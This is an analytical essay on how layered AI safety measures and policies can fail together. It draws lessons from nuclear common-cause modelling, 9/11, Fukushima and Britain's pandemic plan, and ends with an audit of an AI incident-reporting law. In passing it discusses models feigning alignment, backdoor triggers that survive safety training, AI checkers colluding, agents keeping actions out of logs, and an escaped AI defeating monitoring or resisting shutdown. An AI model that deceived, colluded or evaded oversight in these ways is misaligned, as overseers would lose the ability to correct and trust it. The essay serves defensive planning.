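- Growth: capabilities jump suddenly or reach an extreme level.
- Deception: models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check one another cooperate against people.
- Spread: training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
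- Checking: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Carry-over: good behaviour in training doesn't continue in new situations.

Dung and Mai ran no experiments. They read the literature and judged which conditions would threaten each technique, and they call the result exploratory and highly uncertain. Their table comes to this:

| Technique | How it works | Where it may fail |
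|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the good ones | Growth, deception, spread, checking, carry-over |
| AI feedback | An AI system does the rating, following written principles | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same five, and collusion |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner | Growth, collusion, spread, checking, carry-over (cost unclear) |
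| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty | Deception, carry-over |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost (growth and collusion unclear) |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the results | Cost, carry-over |

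Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, the three techniques that cost least, share five weaknesses, so a developer who used all three would have much less protection than three independent layers would give. Dung and Mai also cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues gave a model a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and several standard safety methods used together failed to remove it.

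Sudden or extreme capability growth threatens four of the seven techniques in the table, but not always for the same reason. Human feedback fails when AI becomes so capable that people can't judge its answers, even if it got there slowly. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are more vulnerable to a jump, which could leave the older system too weak to supervise the new one. Grouping these techniques under one heading therefore makes them look somewhat more alike than they are. A slow rise in capability might defeat human feedback but leave weak-to-strong training working, while a jump to far beyond human ability would probably defeat all four.

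Dung and Mai find one promising pair of measures, debate and representation engineering. A deceptive model might fool representation engineering, but debate could expose it, and representation engineering avoids most of debate's weaknesses. They say the pair prevents almost all the failure modes, though according to their table both can still fail at carry-over. Nobody has shown that debate works in a leading AI system or that developers could combine the two.

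Dung and Mai's text and table also conflict. In the table, they leave open whether growth would defeat Scientist AI, but in the text they conclude that it would. They mark iterated amplification in the table as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they say it may be prone to both. Their 2025 preprint had the same mismatches. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four weaknesses instead of two and is no longer among the techniques with the fewest, but the finding about the three cheap techniques doesn't change.

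A shared weakness also matters less if the condition that triggers it is unlikely, and Dung and Mai give no probabilities for these conditions. They also leave out monitoring, testing and government measures, which they expect to fail differently from alignment training.

### AI systems that check one another

Developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI, and researchers have measured how often these layers fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that question difficulty explained little of this trend.

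Using a rival company's model as the checker may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, whereas among human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasters have errors of equal size and no consistent bias, averaging their forecasts cuts the mean squared error by about 53% at a correlation of 0.2, but by only about 15% at 0.77.

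GPT-4o is an old model, and errors in forecasting may not resemble errors in spotting a dangerous action. But if newer models are even more alike, as the capability trend suggests, a company that uses three AI models to check an AI agent gets much less protection than three independent checks would give.

### How nuclear engineers put a number on dependence

Nuclear engineers have dealt for decades with common-cause failure, in which one event disables several components at once, as the tsunami did to backup generators at Fukushima in 2011. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, describes several ways to calculate its probability in a handbook for risk analysts.

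The simplest is the beta factor model. If a component fails with probability *Q*, the model assigns a share β of those failures to causes that disable the whole group. For *n* components that can each do the job alone,

chance that all fail ≈ ((1 − β) × *Q*)^*n* + β × *Q*

For five safety measures that each fail 20% of the time, the results are:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that all five fail |
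|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032% |
| 1% | 0.23% |
| 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 20% |

If only one failure in a hundred has a common cause, the risk is already about seven times what independence predicts.

The beta model ignores causes that disable some components and spare others. The NRC's own risk models therefore use alpha factors, which analysts can calculate from records:

α*k* = (failure events that disabled exactly *k* components) ÷ (all failure events)

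For example, an analyst might have records of 100 failure events in groups of three pumps. One pump failed in 95 of the events, two pumps failed in 3, and all three failed in 2. If each pump fails 1% of the time, the NRC's formula gives a chance of about 1 in 5,000 of losing all three, compared with 1 in a million if the failures were independent.

AI developers could use the formulas now, but they don't have the failure records. The Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* draws on 15 years of failure reports from nuclear plants, whereas AI companies replace their models within months. AI incident reports would provide comparable data only if they listed every safeguard that failed, including those that failed silently. Even good records would not expose a shared assumption that has never failed.

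Nuclear engineers still need judgement. They group components that share a design, an environment or maintenance practices, but the NRC says it has no guidance on how to weigh these links. It also warns that components from different manufacturers may share a design. In 1998 the packing failed in two pumps at the Sequoyah plant, even though one ran on an electric motor and the other on a turbine, a difference that should have protected against a common fault. The NRC advises analysts to treat such hidden links as an uncertainty, because it has too few cases to model them well.

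For AI measures, a planner could try several values of β and see whether the decision changes. If a release looks acceptable when β is 1% but not when it is 10%, and nobody knows which value is closer to the truth, the company hasn't shown that its layers make the release safe.

### When partly dependent layers still help

Adding layers still reduces risk. If β is 10% and each measure fails 20% of the time, a second measure cuts the risk from 20% to about 5.2%, a third to 2.6%, and a fourth to 2.1%. Further measures cannot bring it below 2%, which is the risk from the common cause alone.

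The second layer helps a good deal even when dependence is strong. If half of all failures have a common cause, it cuts the risk from 20% to 11%, but a third layer lowers it by less than one more percentage point. Planners should therefore add similar measures only while independent failures make up much of the remaining risk. After that, a measure with a different weakness would help more, even if it is unreliable. Dung and Mai reach the same conclusion about research funding.

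*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts a study of 224 programming problems and twelve AI models. Combining programs from five models by majority vote improved reliability, but by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. That improvement may still be worth having if the extra programs take few resources to produce.

Attackers are harder to allow for because they can make failures coincide. Someone who can study each layer will look for a method that defeats them all. Even if the layers are independent, an attacker may succeed by trying many times. If five measures together let through 0.032% of attempts, an attacker who makes 10,000 independent attempts has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. Layers therefore help much more against accidents, or against attackers who are caught after a few tries.

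### Policies that rest on the same assumptions

Dung and Mai's method can be extended from alignment techniques to policies. The table below shows the author's reading of the evidence on the six common assumptions, not the result of a study. "Yes" means the measure loses most of its benefit if the assumption fails, "partly" means it loses some, and "no" means it loses little.

| Measure | Gradual growth | Legible warnings | Points of control | Working institutions | Timely response | Trustworthy holders |
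|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| If-then commitments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Licences for powerful models | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Chip tracking | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Human approval of agents' actions | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Screening of DNA orders | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No |

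Five of the six measures need points of control. If someone released a cheap model as capable as the best ones, the testing rule, the company promises, the licences, the chip register and the human reviewers would all miss the people who used it. DNA screening would still work if DNA suppliers cooperated, though a very capable AI might disguise a dangerous sequence.

Pre-release tests and if-then commitments have nearly the same row, as expected, since a test result usually triggers the commitment. They are better understood as two parts of one measure than as two layers.

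Measures also count as layers only if they protect against the same danger. DNA screening does not protect against cyberattacks, so a portfolio of ten measures may contain only one layer against some dangers. Planners therefore need to count layers separately for each danger.

One event could also break three or four of the six assumptions at once. If capabilities grew very suddenly, people would have less time to respond and fewer warnings from weak systems, and laws would go out of date sooner.

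Sometimes two measures depend on opposite assumptions, which makes them less likely to fail together. Licences work best if a few companies control AI, while measures that protect hospitals and laboratories matter most if everyone has it. A government that prepares both has something useful in either case, and is better protected than it would be if the two assumptions were independent.

### Plans with more than one route

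Michael Dickens turned this idea into a proposal in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (June 2026). He criticises "depth-first" plans, in which each step depends on its own condition and the whole plan fails if any condition is false. He finds at least eight such conditions in Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, including its assumption of gradual growth. The plan also requires that tests can draw out dangerous abilities, that the company will devote enough computing power to alignment instead of something more profitable, and that an AI able to solve alignment won't itself threaten humanity. If each of the eight had an independent 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43% of the time.

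A breadth-first plan includes actions that work when the conditions for other actions fail. In Dickens's outline, action X depends on condition A. Action Y works even if A is false, but depends on B. Action Z works if both are false, but depends on C. If each condition has an independent 60% chance of holding, at least one holds about 94% of the time. A depth-first plan that needed all three would succeed only about 22% of the time.

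Dickens slightly overstates his case when he says that any one false condition would make Google DeepMind's plan fail. As he acknowledges, the company has two lines of defence, one to make models aligned and another to limit the harm if they aren't. Some of its protections against misuse would be useful even if AI never helped to solve alignment. But his main criticism holds for the parts of the plan that need capabilities to grow predictably, because a second safeguard that developers expect to build later depends on the same period of time being available as the first.

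A breadth-first plan is fairly easy to describe for engineered viruses. AI companies can train their models to refuse dangerous requests. If an attacker uses a model without such training, DNA suppliers can refuse the order. If he finds a careless supplier, health agencies can detect the outbreak early and distribute protective equipment. These three measures depend on different people and mostly on different conditions.

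A third route is much harder to find against a superhuman AI that has escaped its developer's control, because the same abilities might let it defeat monitoring, security and human investigators together. Most extra routes would have to come before the escape. Dung and Mai suggest keeping other training methods in reserve, so that developers could switch if the current ones began to produce models that resist shutdown. Developers would have to pay for research on methods they might never use, and notice the resistance while they could still replace the model.

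## Preparedness plans outside AI that failed with an assumption

Nobody can yet study how an AI safety plan performs in a catastrophe, but investigators have studied plans for hijackings, nuclear accidents and pandemics. In three well-documented cases, they traced much of the failure to an assumption that somebody had already questioned.

### The hijacking protocol of 11 September 2001

In 2001 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, shared a protocol for hijackings with NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada. According to the 9/11 Commission's *We Have Some Planes*, the first chapter of the official report on the attacks, it had five steps:

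1. The pilot alerts the controller by radio, or sets the aircraft's transponder, which broadcasts its identity and altitude, to a hijacking code.
2. The controller tells a supervisor, and the news travels up to a hijack coordinator at FAA headquarters.
3. The coordinator asks the Pentagon's command centre for a fighter escort.
4. The command centre asks the office of the Secretary of Defense for approval.
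5. The order goes down NORAD's chain of command, and a fighter follows five miles behind the airliner to watch it.

Under the Common Strategy, airline crews were to accommodate hijackers' demands, land safely and leave the rest to the police or the army. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Counterterrorism Evolves* (2004), the strategy came from decades of experience with scores of hijackings. In the FAA's records, the longer a hijacking lasted, the more likely it was to end peacefully.

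The protocol assumed that the aircraft would be easy to identify, that officials would have time to consult one another, and that the hijackers would want to negotiate. The Common Strategy depended on that last assumption, and one FAA official said that "suicide wasn't in the game plan".

Several people had considered that hijackers might use a plane as a weapon. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* recounts a 1998 exercise in which Richard Clarke, a White House counterterrorism official, imagined terrorists flying a jet full of explosives towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could launch fighters but had no way to get the president's orders on when to shoot. In August 1999 the FAA's own intelligence office listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among its scenarios, but judged it unlikely because hijackers who died couldn't negotiate the release of prisoners. Military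 planners dropped an exercise about an airliner crashing into the Pentagon, partly because they thought it unrealistic.

On September 11, 2001, hijackers turned off the transponders on three of the four aircraft, and the military learned of each hijacking too late to intercept the plane.

| Flight | Likely takeover | When the military heard | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:14 | 8:38 | 8:46 |
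| United 175 | 8:42–8:46 | 9:03 | 9:03 |
| American 77 | 8:51–8:54 | 9:34, as a missing aircraft | 9:37 |
| United 93 | 9:28 | 10:07 | 10:03 |

The air defenders had nine minutes' notice before the first crash only because controllers in Boston ignored the protocol and telephoned them directly. At about 9:36, the controllers in Cleveland who were following United 93 asked whether anyone had requested fighters. The FAA's national command centre told them that people much higher up had to decide. Thirteen minutes later nobody had decided, and United 93 crashed before anyone made the request.

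The military protocol failed, and following every step correctly wouldn't have helped, because an escort five miles behind an airliner couldn't have stopped the plane from hitting a building. The protocol also did some harm, because people who followed the chain of command lost time that the Boston controllers saved by bypassing it.

The Common Strategy comes closer to a reversal, since cooperation gave suicide hijackers what they needed. It would also have weakened other protections. When officials proposed stronger cockpit doors in early 2001, the head of the pilots' security committee said he would open any door if hijackers had a noose around a flight attendant's neck. We can't know how many crew members would have resisted successfully with different training. The hijackers attacked quickly and stabbed several people, so some crews had little chance to follow any strategy.

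### The tsunami at Fukushima

Engineers designed the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's north-eastern coast, to survive losing outside electricity. Reactors need cooling even after they shut down, so the plant had emergency diesel generators to power the pumps. If equipment failed, further safety systems were supposed to keep an accident under control.

These protections shared an assumption about the height of the sea. The original design allowed for a tsunami of about 3 metres, and by 2002 the plant's operator, TEPCO, had raised its estimate to 5.7 metres. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, planners also assumed that no plant would lose all its power for more than a short time, and they didn't consider a crisis in several reactors at once.

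TEPCO had questioned the assumed tsunami height. In 2002 a Japanese government research body proposed a new model of where large earthquakes might occur. When TEPCO applied the model in 2008, it calculated a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres at the site. The company kept studying the problem but built no extra protection. Business Standard quotes the international agency's finding that the regulator didn't require prompt action either. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, published by the National Diet of Japan, adds that regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity.

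On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent tsunami waves of about 14 to 15 metres over the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Hirose (2024) lists six outside power lines lost to the earthquake and eleven of twelve emergency generators lost to the tsunami. Two of the eleven generators stayed dry, but they were lost in the same common-cause failure because the flood destroyed the electrical equipment that connected them to the reactors.

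The fuel melted in three reactors, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. The one surviving generator, at Unit 6, was cooled by air instead of seawater, and staff used it to keep Units 5 and 6 safe.

Most of the defences at Fukushima Daiichi stopped working, but confidence in them had already done harm. Operators hadn't trained for a loss of power in several reactors, because almost everyone believed that Japanese plants were too safe for it to happen. One protection against earthquakes may also have made the flood worse. Before construction, TEPCO cut a 35-metre coastal bluff down to about 10 metres, partly so that the reactors could rest on solid rock. The lower site also made it cheaper to pump seawater.

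The inquiries differ on how much blame this deserves. According to Banks's *The Fukushima accident*, the parliamentary commission said the accident "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". The commission also described collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO. Nuclear Engineering International notes that it called their relationship "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator served the company it was supposed to control. The international agency uses milder language and puts more weight on a shared belief that the plants were safe, which discouraged people from challenging the level of protection. Both explanations fit the fact that TEPCO calculated a dangerous wave and then kept studying it for three years.

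### Britain's plan for influenza

When Covid-19 reached Britain in January 2020, the government's only pandemic strategy was nine years old and written for influenza. It relied on antiviral drugs until a vaccine arrived, and on helping hospitals, mortuaries and businesses cope with large numbers of sick and dead people.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report (Module 1, July 2024) concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza. Britain's strategy included a robustness claim that officials could adapt its plans to an outbreak of something like SARS, a coronavirus that had killed almost 800 people in 2002–2004. But the strategy also assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, so it contained little about how to try. This assumption probably mattered more than the focus on influenza, because an unusually deadly influenza would also have given the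 government reason to consider mass testing, contact tracing and closing schools, and Britain had no detailed plans for doing any of these on a national scale.

Health agencies had practised for a coronavirus in February 2016, when Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS, a more lethal relative of SARS. Participants asked for a study of quarantine and home isolation. That October a much larger exercise, Cygnus, tested the response to influenza and produced 22 recommendations. Only eight were complete by June 2020, partly because the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

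In the 2017 edition of its public risk register, the government estimated that pandemic influenza could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people in Britain, but that a new infectious disease might kill up to 100. By the end of 2023, Covid-19 had contributed to more than 235,000 deaths there, over two thousand times the upper estimate for a new disease.

Ministers effectively abandoned the strategy in the first months of 2020 and improvised a national lockdown. But hospitals still used protective equipment stockpiled for influenza, and lawyers based the emergency Coronavirus Act on a bill that officials had drafted after Cygnus.

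Whether the rest of the plan was useless or harmful depends on what Britain would have done without it. A government with no plan might have reacted even more slowly, but a plan that treated the spread as unstoppable gave officials a reason not to build the means of stopping it. The inquiry's second report, in November 2025, cited modelling suggesting that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. That estimate supports the claim that Britain acted too late, but it can't show how much of the delay was due to the influenza plan and how much to the people in charge.

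### The country rankings

Outside experts had rated Britain highly too. In October 2019 the American organisations Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9, and Britain had the highest score for responding rapidly. New Zealand, which later kept Covid-19 deaths very low, came 35th.

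Abbey and colleagues found in 2020 that the Global Health Security Index didn't predict how well wealthy countries were handling the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2022, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators published a larger study of 177 countries in the Lancet, which found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infections or deaths. People's trust in their government and in one another predicted these outcomes better. The index mostly measured what countries were able to do, so anyone who used it to predict results also had to assume that leaders would use these abilities and that the public would cooperate.

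However, part of the apparent failure may come from how countries count deaths. Suppose a well-prepared country has 1,000 Covid-19 deaths per million people and records 90% of them, while a poorly prepared one has 1,500 and records 20%. The official figures would be 900 and 300, so the country that did better would appear three times as bad. Rich countries also have older populations, and Covid-19 was much more dangerous to old people.

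In 2023, Ledesma and colleagues tried to correct for both problems by comparing excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) and adjusting for age. With these corrections, countries with higher scores did better on average, though the United States still did much worse than expected from its score. Several members of the team had worked on the index and had an interest in defending it, but their corrections were reasonable. Together, the studies suggest that general preparedness helped somewhat, but that a high rank was poor evidence that any particular government would respond well.

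The index had been more cautious than many people who quoted its ranking. It warned that no country was fully prepared, and the average score was only about 40. It also ranked the United States 175th for access to health care, a weakness that the country's first place overall concealed.

### An order that nobody had rehearsed

On the morning the hijacking protocol failed, the FAA also improvised successfully. After learning at 9:42 that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon, Ben Sliney, its national operations manager, ordered every aircraft in American airspace to land at the nearest airport, an order nobody had given before. About 4,500 aircraft soon landed without incident, according to the 9/11 Commission. Canada took in more than 200 airliners that could no longer enter the United States, and the small town of Gander sheltered over 6,000 of their passengers for several days.

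General preparation worked here because the emergency called for skills that controllers used every day. They knew how to find airports, keep aircraft apart and guide them down, whatever the reason for landing. The command centre could also make the decision itself. At 9:25, it stopped all take-offs while FAA executives were still discussing whether to do so. The request for fighters needed senior approval and the help of a second organisation, and it got neither.

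The landing also depended on assumptions, such as working radios, cooperative pilots and reasonable weather, which all held on that clear day. It didn't stop any of the four hijacked aircraft. Three had already crashed, and United 93 went down because its passengers attacked the hijackers less than half an hour after the takeover. They had learned about the other attacks by telephone and realised that cooperation wouldn't save them, so they gave up an assumption that had guided crews since the 1960s.

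### Hindsight and earlier doubts

After a disaster, investigators know which assumption was false and can usually find someone who doubted it, which can make planners look more careless than they were. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more theory among tens of thousands of warnings, and probably hundreds of thousands. The 9/11 Commission noted that a signal that looks clear after an attack had many conflicting meanings before it.

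Suppose an agency relies on 200 assumptions, and people have questioned 50 of them in writing. Over twenty years, two of those 50 fail and the other 198 assumptions hold. Investigators would find an earlier written warning for both failures, even though a questioned assumption had only a 4% chance of failing.

By the break-even test used earlier for the reporting rule, even a 4% chance justifies spending $20 million to put a generator on higher ground if that would prevent more than $500 million of damage. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at 21.5 trillion yen, close to $200 billion.

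The same reasoning applies to the Common Strategy. Imagine that cooperating saves an average of 5 lives in a traditional hijacking, compared with resisting, and that resisting saves an average of 500 in a suicide attack. Crews should then resist if the chance of a suicide attack is above

5 ÷ (5 + 500) ≈ 1%

The training could therefore have been wrong even if the FAA's analysts were right that suicide hijackings were unlikely. The numbers are invented, but the analysts did call the attack unlikely in their paper without working out how unlikely it had to be for the training to make sense.

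It is fairer to judge planners by what they had in writing at the time, and by that standard the failure at Fukushima is the hardest to excuse. TEPCO had an estimate for its own site of a tsunami nearly three times the height it had planned for. It could have waterproofed rooms or moved equipment without being sure that the estimate was right. Flooding had also disabled safety systems at the Blayais nuclear plant in France in 1999.

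British planners had good reason to expect influenza, which had caused four pandemics since 1918. They had much less reason to think any other new disease would kill no more than about 100 people, since SARS and MERS had shown that coronaviruses could spread between countries and kill a large share of those they infected. The case against American officials is weaker. They had imagined suicide hijackings but had little specific evidence that one was coming, and AVweb reported that no American airliner had been hijacked for 15 years. The FAA's spokeswoman was wrong, though, to tell reporters that nobody had contemplated suicide hijackers before the attacks (AVweb's *…Operational Mayhem*), because the agency's own analysts had done so in 1999.

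Some assumptions fail without any useful warning. Most Japanese scientists didn't think a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Fukushima was credible, and the ground shook harder than the plant's designers had allowed for. Yet the IAEA found no sign that the shaking had damaged the main safety features, because Japanese engineers had built in wide margins against earthquakes. The parliamentary commission thought the shaking might have damaged some equipment in Unit 1. If the IAEA is right, the plant survived this false assumption and failed because of another, which its owner had tested on paper.

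## How to audit a claim of robustness

Three years before the 2011 tsunami, TEPCO calculated the size of wave that could flood the Fukushima plant, but it built no extra protection. An audit can fail in the same way if it only lists a measure's assumptions. It also has to identify which assumptions matter and, for each of those, specify what people will watch for and what they will do if they see it. Military planners, policy analysts, bank supervisors and AI researchers have each developed a method for part of this.

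### Needing every assumption or only one

Whichever method auditors use, they should ask how a measure's assumptions combine. If a measure has three independent assumptions, each with an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is about 51%.

If it needs all three: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%

If it needs any single one: 1 − (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 99%

A supporter could truthfully say of either measure that each of its assumptions is likely to hold, but the one that needs all of them to hold works about half the time, while the one that needs only one almost always works. Testing before release is like the first, because it can fail if testers miss one danger or if one developer's models go untested. A government that can hear of an accident from the company, the victim or a whistleblower is closer to the second, because it needs only one of them to report it.

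The 51% and 99% figures rely on the three assumptions being independent. If the assumptions are always true or false together, both measures work 80% of the time, so the first is more reliable than it would be under independence and the second is less reliable.

### Assumption-based planning

The method that RAND developed for the US Army starts from a plan that already exists and has five steps:

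1. Find the plan's assumptions, including unstated ones, by reading documents, interviewing planners and watching how the organisation works.
2. Pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.
3. Choose signposts, events that would show that one of these assumptions is weakening.
4. Take shaping actions, which help an assumption to hold.
5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

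In Dewar's example of a dinner for two, the plan assumes a dry evening on the patio, so a forecast of rain is a signpost. If the car has been unreliable, repairing it is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour today whether you could borrow her car on Friday is a hedging action.

Hedging is harder than shaping because planners have to imagine that a possible failure has already happened and plan again. Dewar and colleagues recommend inventing a plausible world in which the assumption has failed and exploring what the organisation would wish it had done. They also say signposts should be unambiguous and not produced by someone trying to mislead. This standard is hard to meet for AI, since a model may behave well because it recognises a test, and a company chooses which of its results to publish.

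The most dangerous assumptions are often the hardest to notice. Someone planning a seafood dinner may never wonder whether the guest likes seafood. A plan can also create new assumptions. For example, a government that builds an off switch for AI then depends on keeping the switch out of the wrong hands.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making uses computer simulations to look for futures in which a plan fails. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle of four steps. First, people agree on their goals, options and uncertainties. Next, analysts run each option through many simulated futures. Then they search the results for the conditions that best separate success from failure. Finally, they compare trade-offs, and the cycle begins again with improved options.

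As a toy example, suppose a law on reporting AI incidents succeeds if at least 20% of serious incidents lead to official action. Three shares are uncertain: the share of incidents that developers notice, the share of those that they report, and the share of reports that officials act on. If each can be 10%, 50% or 90%, there are 27 possible futures. In each one, the product of the three shares is the share of incidents that lead to official action.

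The law succeeds in 7 of the 27 futures. It fails in all 19 where at least one share is 10%, and also when all three are 50%. An analyst might then add outside checks that raise the lowest detection rate from 10% to 50%. With these checks, the law succeeds in 10 futures, but in most of the remaining failures companies still don't report or officials still don't act. These counts aren't probabilities, because nothing shows that the 27 futures are equally likely.

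Real studies are much larger. The model behind Robalino and Lempert's climate study had 30 uncertain inputs. Although all 1,611 futures reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000, their emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.

Mengesha recommends this approach for AI because people can use it without first agreeing on a forecast. However, a simulation can reveal only the failures its programmers made possible. If they leave out models that deceive their developers, no plan will fail for that reason in any run.

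### Reverse stress testing

An ordinary stress test in banking starts with a scenario, such as a recession, and estimates the losses. Open Risk Manual's *Reverse Stress Testing* explains that in a reverse stress test, analysts first define a failure, such as a business that is no longer viable, and then look for circumstances that might cause it.

The European Central Bank ran a large exercise of this kind in 2026. The bank told 110 banks to imagine that their main capital ratio had fallen by three percentage points, according to sofokleous10.gr's *Πέρασαν οι τράπεζες το γεωπολιτικό stress test της ΕΚΤ* (2026). Each had to design a plausible geopolitical crisis that would cause that fall and describe how it would respond.

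The exercise exposed hidden assumptions in the banks' remedies. Some planned to raise money by selling loan portfolios at favourable prices, although few buyers would be willing in a general crisis. Several also expected heavy losses of capital but only mild trouble finding cash, which the central bank didn't consider fully realistic.

An AI company could begin by imagining an equally specific failure, such as its agents having been breaking into hospitals for six months without any authority knowing. Staff would have to explain how this happened, and couldn't reply that it never would. They might suggest that nobody read the logs, that lawyers decided the law didn't apply, or that the agents had found a way to keep their actions out of the logs. Someone who started from the text of a reporting law might easily miss the possibility that agents could evade logging.

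Bank supervisors were slow to require the method. The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on institutions stress testing* (2018) cites a review showing that only a few national authorities required it, often just for planning how a bank would recover from a crisis.

### Declare and justify

Barnett and Thiergart would make AI developers do part of the audit themselves, under a rule with four steps:

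1. A developer that uses tests to argue for a model's safety lists the assumptions behind them.
2. It justifies each assumption and publishes the result, unless publication would tell attackers about new methods.
3. Independent experts review the justifications.
4. Development stops if the tests reveal unacceptable danger, or if the developer leaves out the list or fails to justify it.

They suggest three assumptions for models that already exist and seven for forecasts about future ones. Developers could easily overlook two of the seven. One is that someone is tracking everything that makes models more capable, including better data and algorithms. The other is that forecasters can turn this information into accurate predictions. A good forecasting record would support the second assumption, but there may be too few generations of models before a dangerous one to build such a record.

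For high-risk systems, Barnett and Thiergart want each assumption to hold with very high probability. The standard has to be strict because there are many assumptions. If each of the seven assumptions about future models had an independent 95% chance of holding, there would be only about a 70% chance that all seven hold.

Barnett and Thiergart believe that developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would have to stop much of today's most advanced AI development. A government that didn't want to do that would be tempted to accept weak justifications, and the rule would then produce paperwork without much protection. Even without the fourth step, the first two would let outsiders see what a company's case for safety depends on.

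### An audit of mandatory incident reporting

A law could require developers of the most advanced AI models to report serious incidents to a public agency by a fixed deadline. The claim to audit is that such a law is worth having however AI develops, which is close to the view both camps take in their joint essay. The judgements in the table are informal, and another auditor might dispute some of them.

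| Assumption | Load-bearing? | Vulnerable? | If it fails | Signpost | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers notice incidents | Yes | Yes | Collapse, or reversal if officials take silence for safety | Victims or researchers find incidents first | Let victims, cloud companies and whistleblowers report too |
| Developers keep looking for incidents that they would have to report | Yes | Yes | Reversal | Reports fall while the use of agents grows | Outside experts check samples of the logs |
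| Agents can't hide their actions from the logs | Yes | Yes | Collapse, or reversal if clean logs reassure people | Outside network records don't match the developer's | Keep separate logs that agents can't reach |
| The legal definition covers the incident | Yes | Yes | Collapse | Serious incidents reach the press but not the agency | Let the agency widen the definition without a new law |
| Officials understand the reports and act on them | Yes | Yes | Collapse | Reports pile up, or the same flaw appears twice | Make developers warn victims directly |
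| The law covers whoever runs the dangerous systems | Yes | Yes, within a few years | Collapse for all other systems | More incidents involve open-weight models | Collect reports from banks, hospitals and other victims |
| Smaller incidents come before a catastrophe | Yes | Yes | Collapse | New models gain dangerous skills between tests | Keep safeguards that need no warning |
| Attackers can't exploit the reports | Yes | Yes | Reversal | Attackers copy a method soon after a report | Withhold technical details until the flaw is repaired |
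| Developers can afford to file reports | Yes | No | Collapse | Small developers ask for exemptions | Provide a simple form |
| Experts agree on when AI will become dangerous | No | Already false | Little effect | None needed | None needed |

The last row explains much of the appeal of incident reporting, which people can support without sharing a forecast. But eight of the other nine assumptions are both load-bearing and vulnerable, so the law isn't robust just because people agree on it.

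Even the largest developers may fail to notice incidents, as OpenAI's late discovery of the Medicare breach showed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies from 0% to 100% on many criteria. Nine companies scored 10% or less on monitoring for new kinds of risk after release. Seven scored zero on internal audit, the staff who check whether a company's own procedures work.

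Reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for problems, because a developer that doesn't read its logs has nothing to report. Lawmakers could counter this by requiring monitoring and reserving the heaviest penalties for companies that hide what they know.

Legal definitions are fragile because AI incidents don't fall into neat categories. Mengesha notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency gives countries a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, so they don't have to argue about terms during a crisis. AI harms can spread from one field to another or emerge gradually as psychological damage to vulnerable users, so a list of incidents written this year will probably omit some that occur next year.

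Adding a second source of information helps, but only up to a point. Suppose developers notice 80% of incidents and report 80% of those, and officials act on 80% of the incidents they hear about. About 51% of incidents then lead to action. If victims independently told the agency about half of all incidents, the share would be

(1 − 0.36 × 0.5) × 0.8 ≈ 66%

where 0.36 is the share of incidents that developers don't report. Even perfect information couldn't raise the result above 80%, because officials still ignore one incident in five. A government that already has several sources should therefore spend its next million on people who can act on the reports.

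The audit leaves a narrower claim. A reporting law is worth having while most dangerous systems belong to developers that it covers and incidents still leave time to respond, provided that

- developers have to look for incidents as well as report them
- the agency has people who can understand the reports and powers to act on them
- nobody relaxes another safeguard because few reports have arrived

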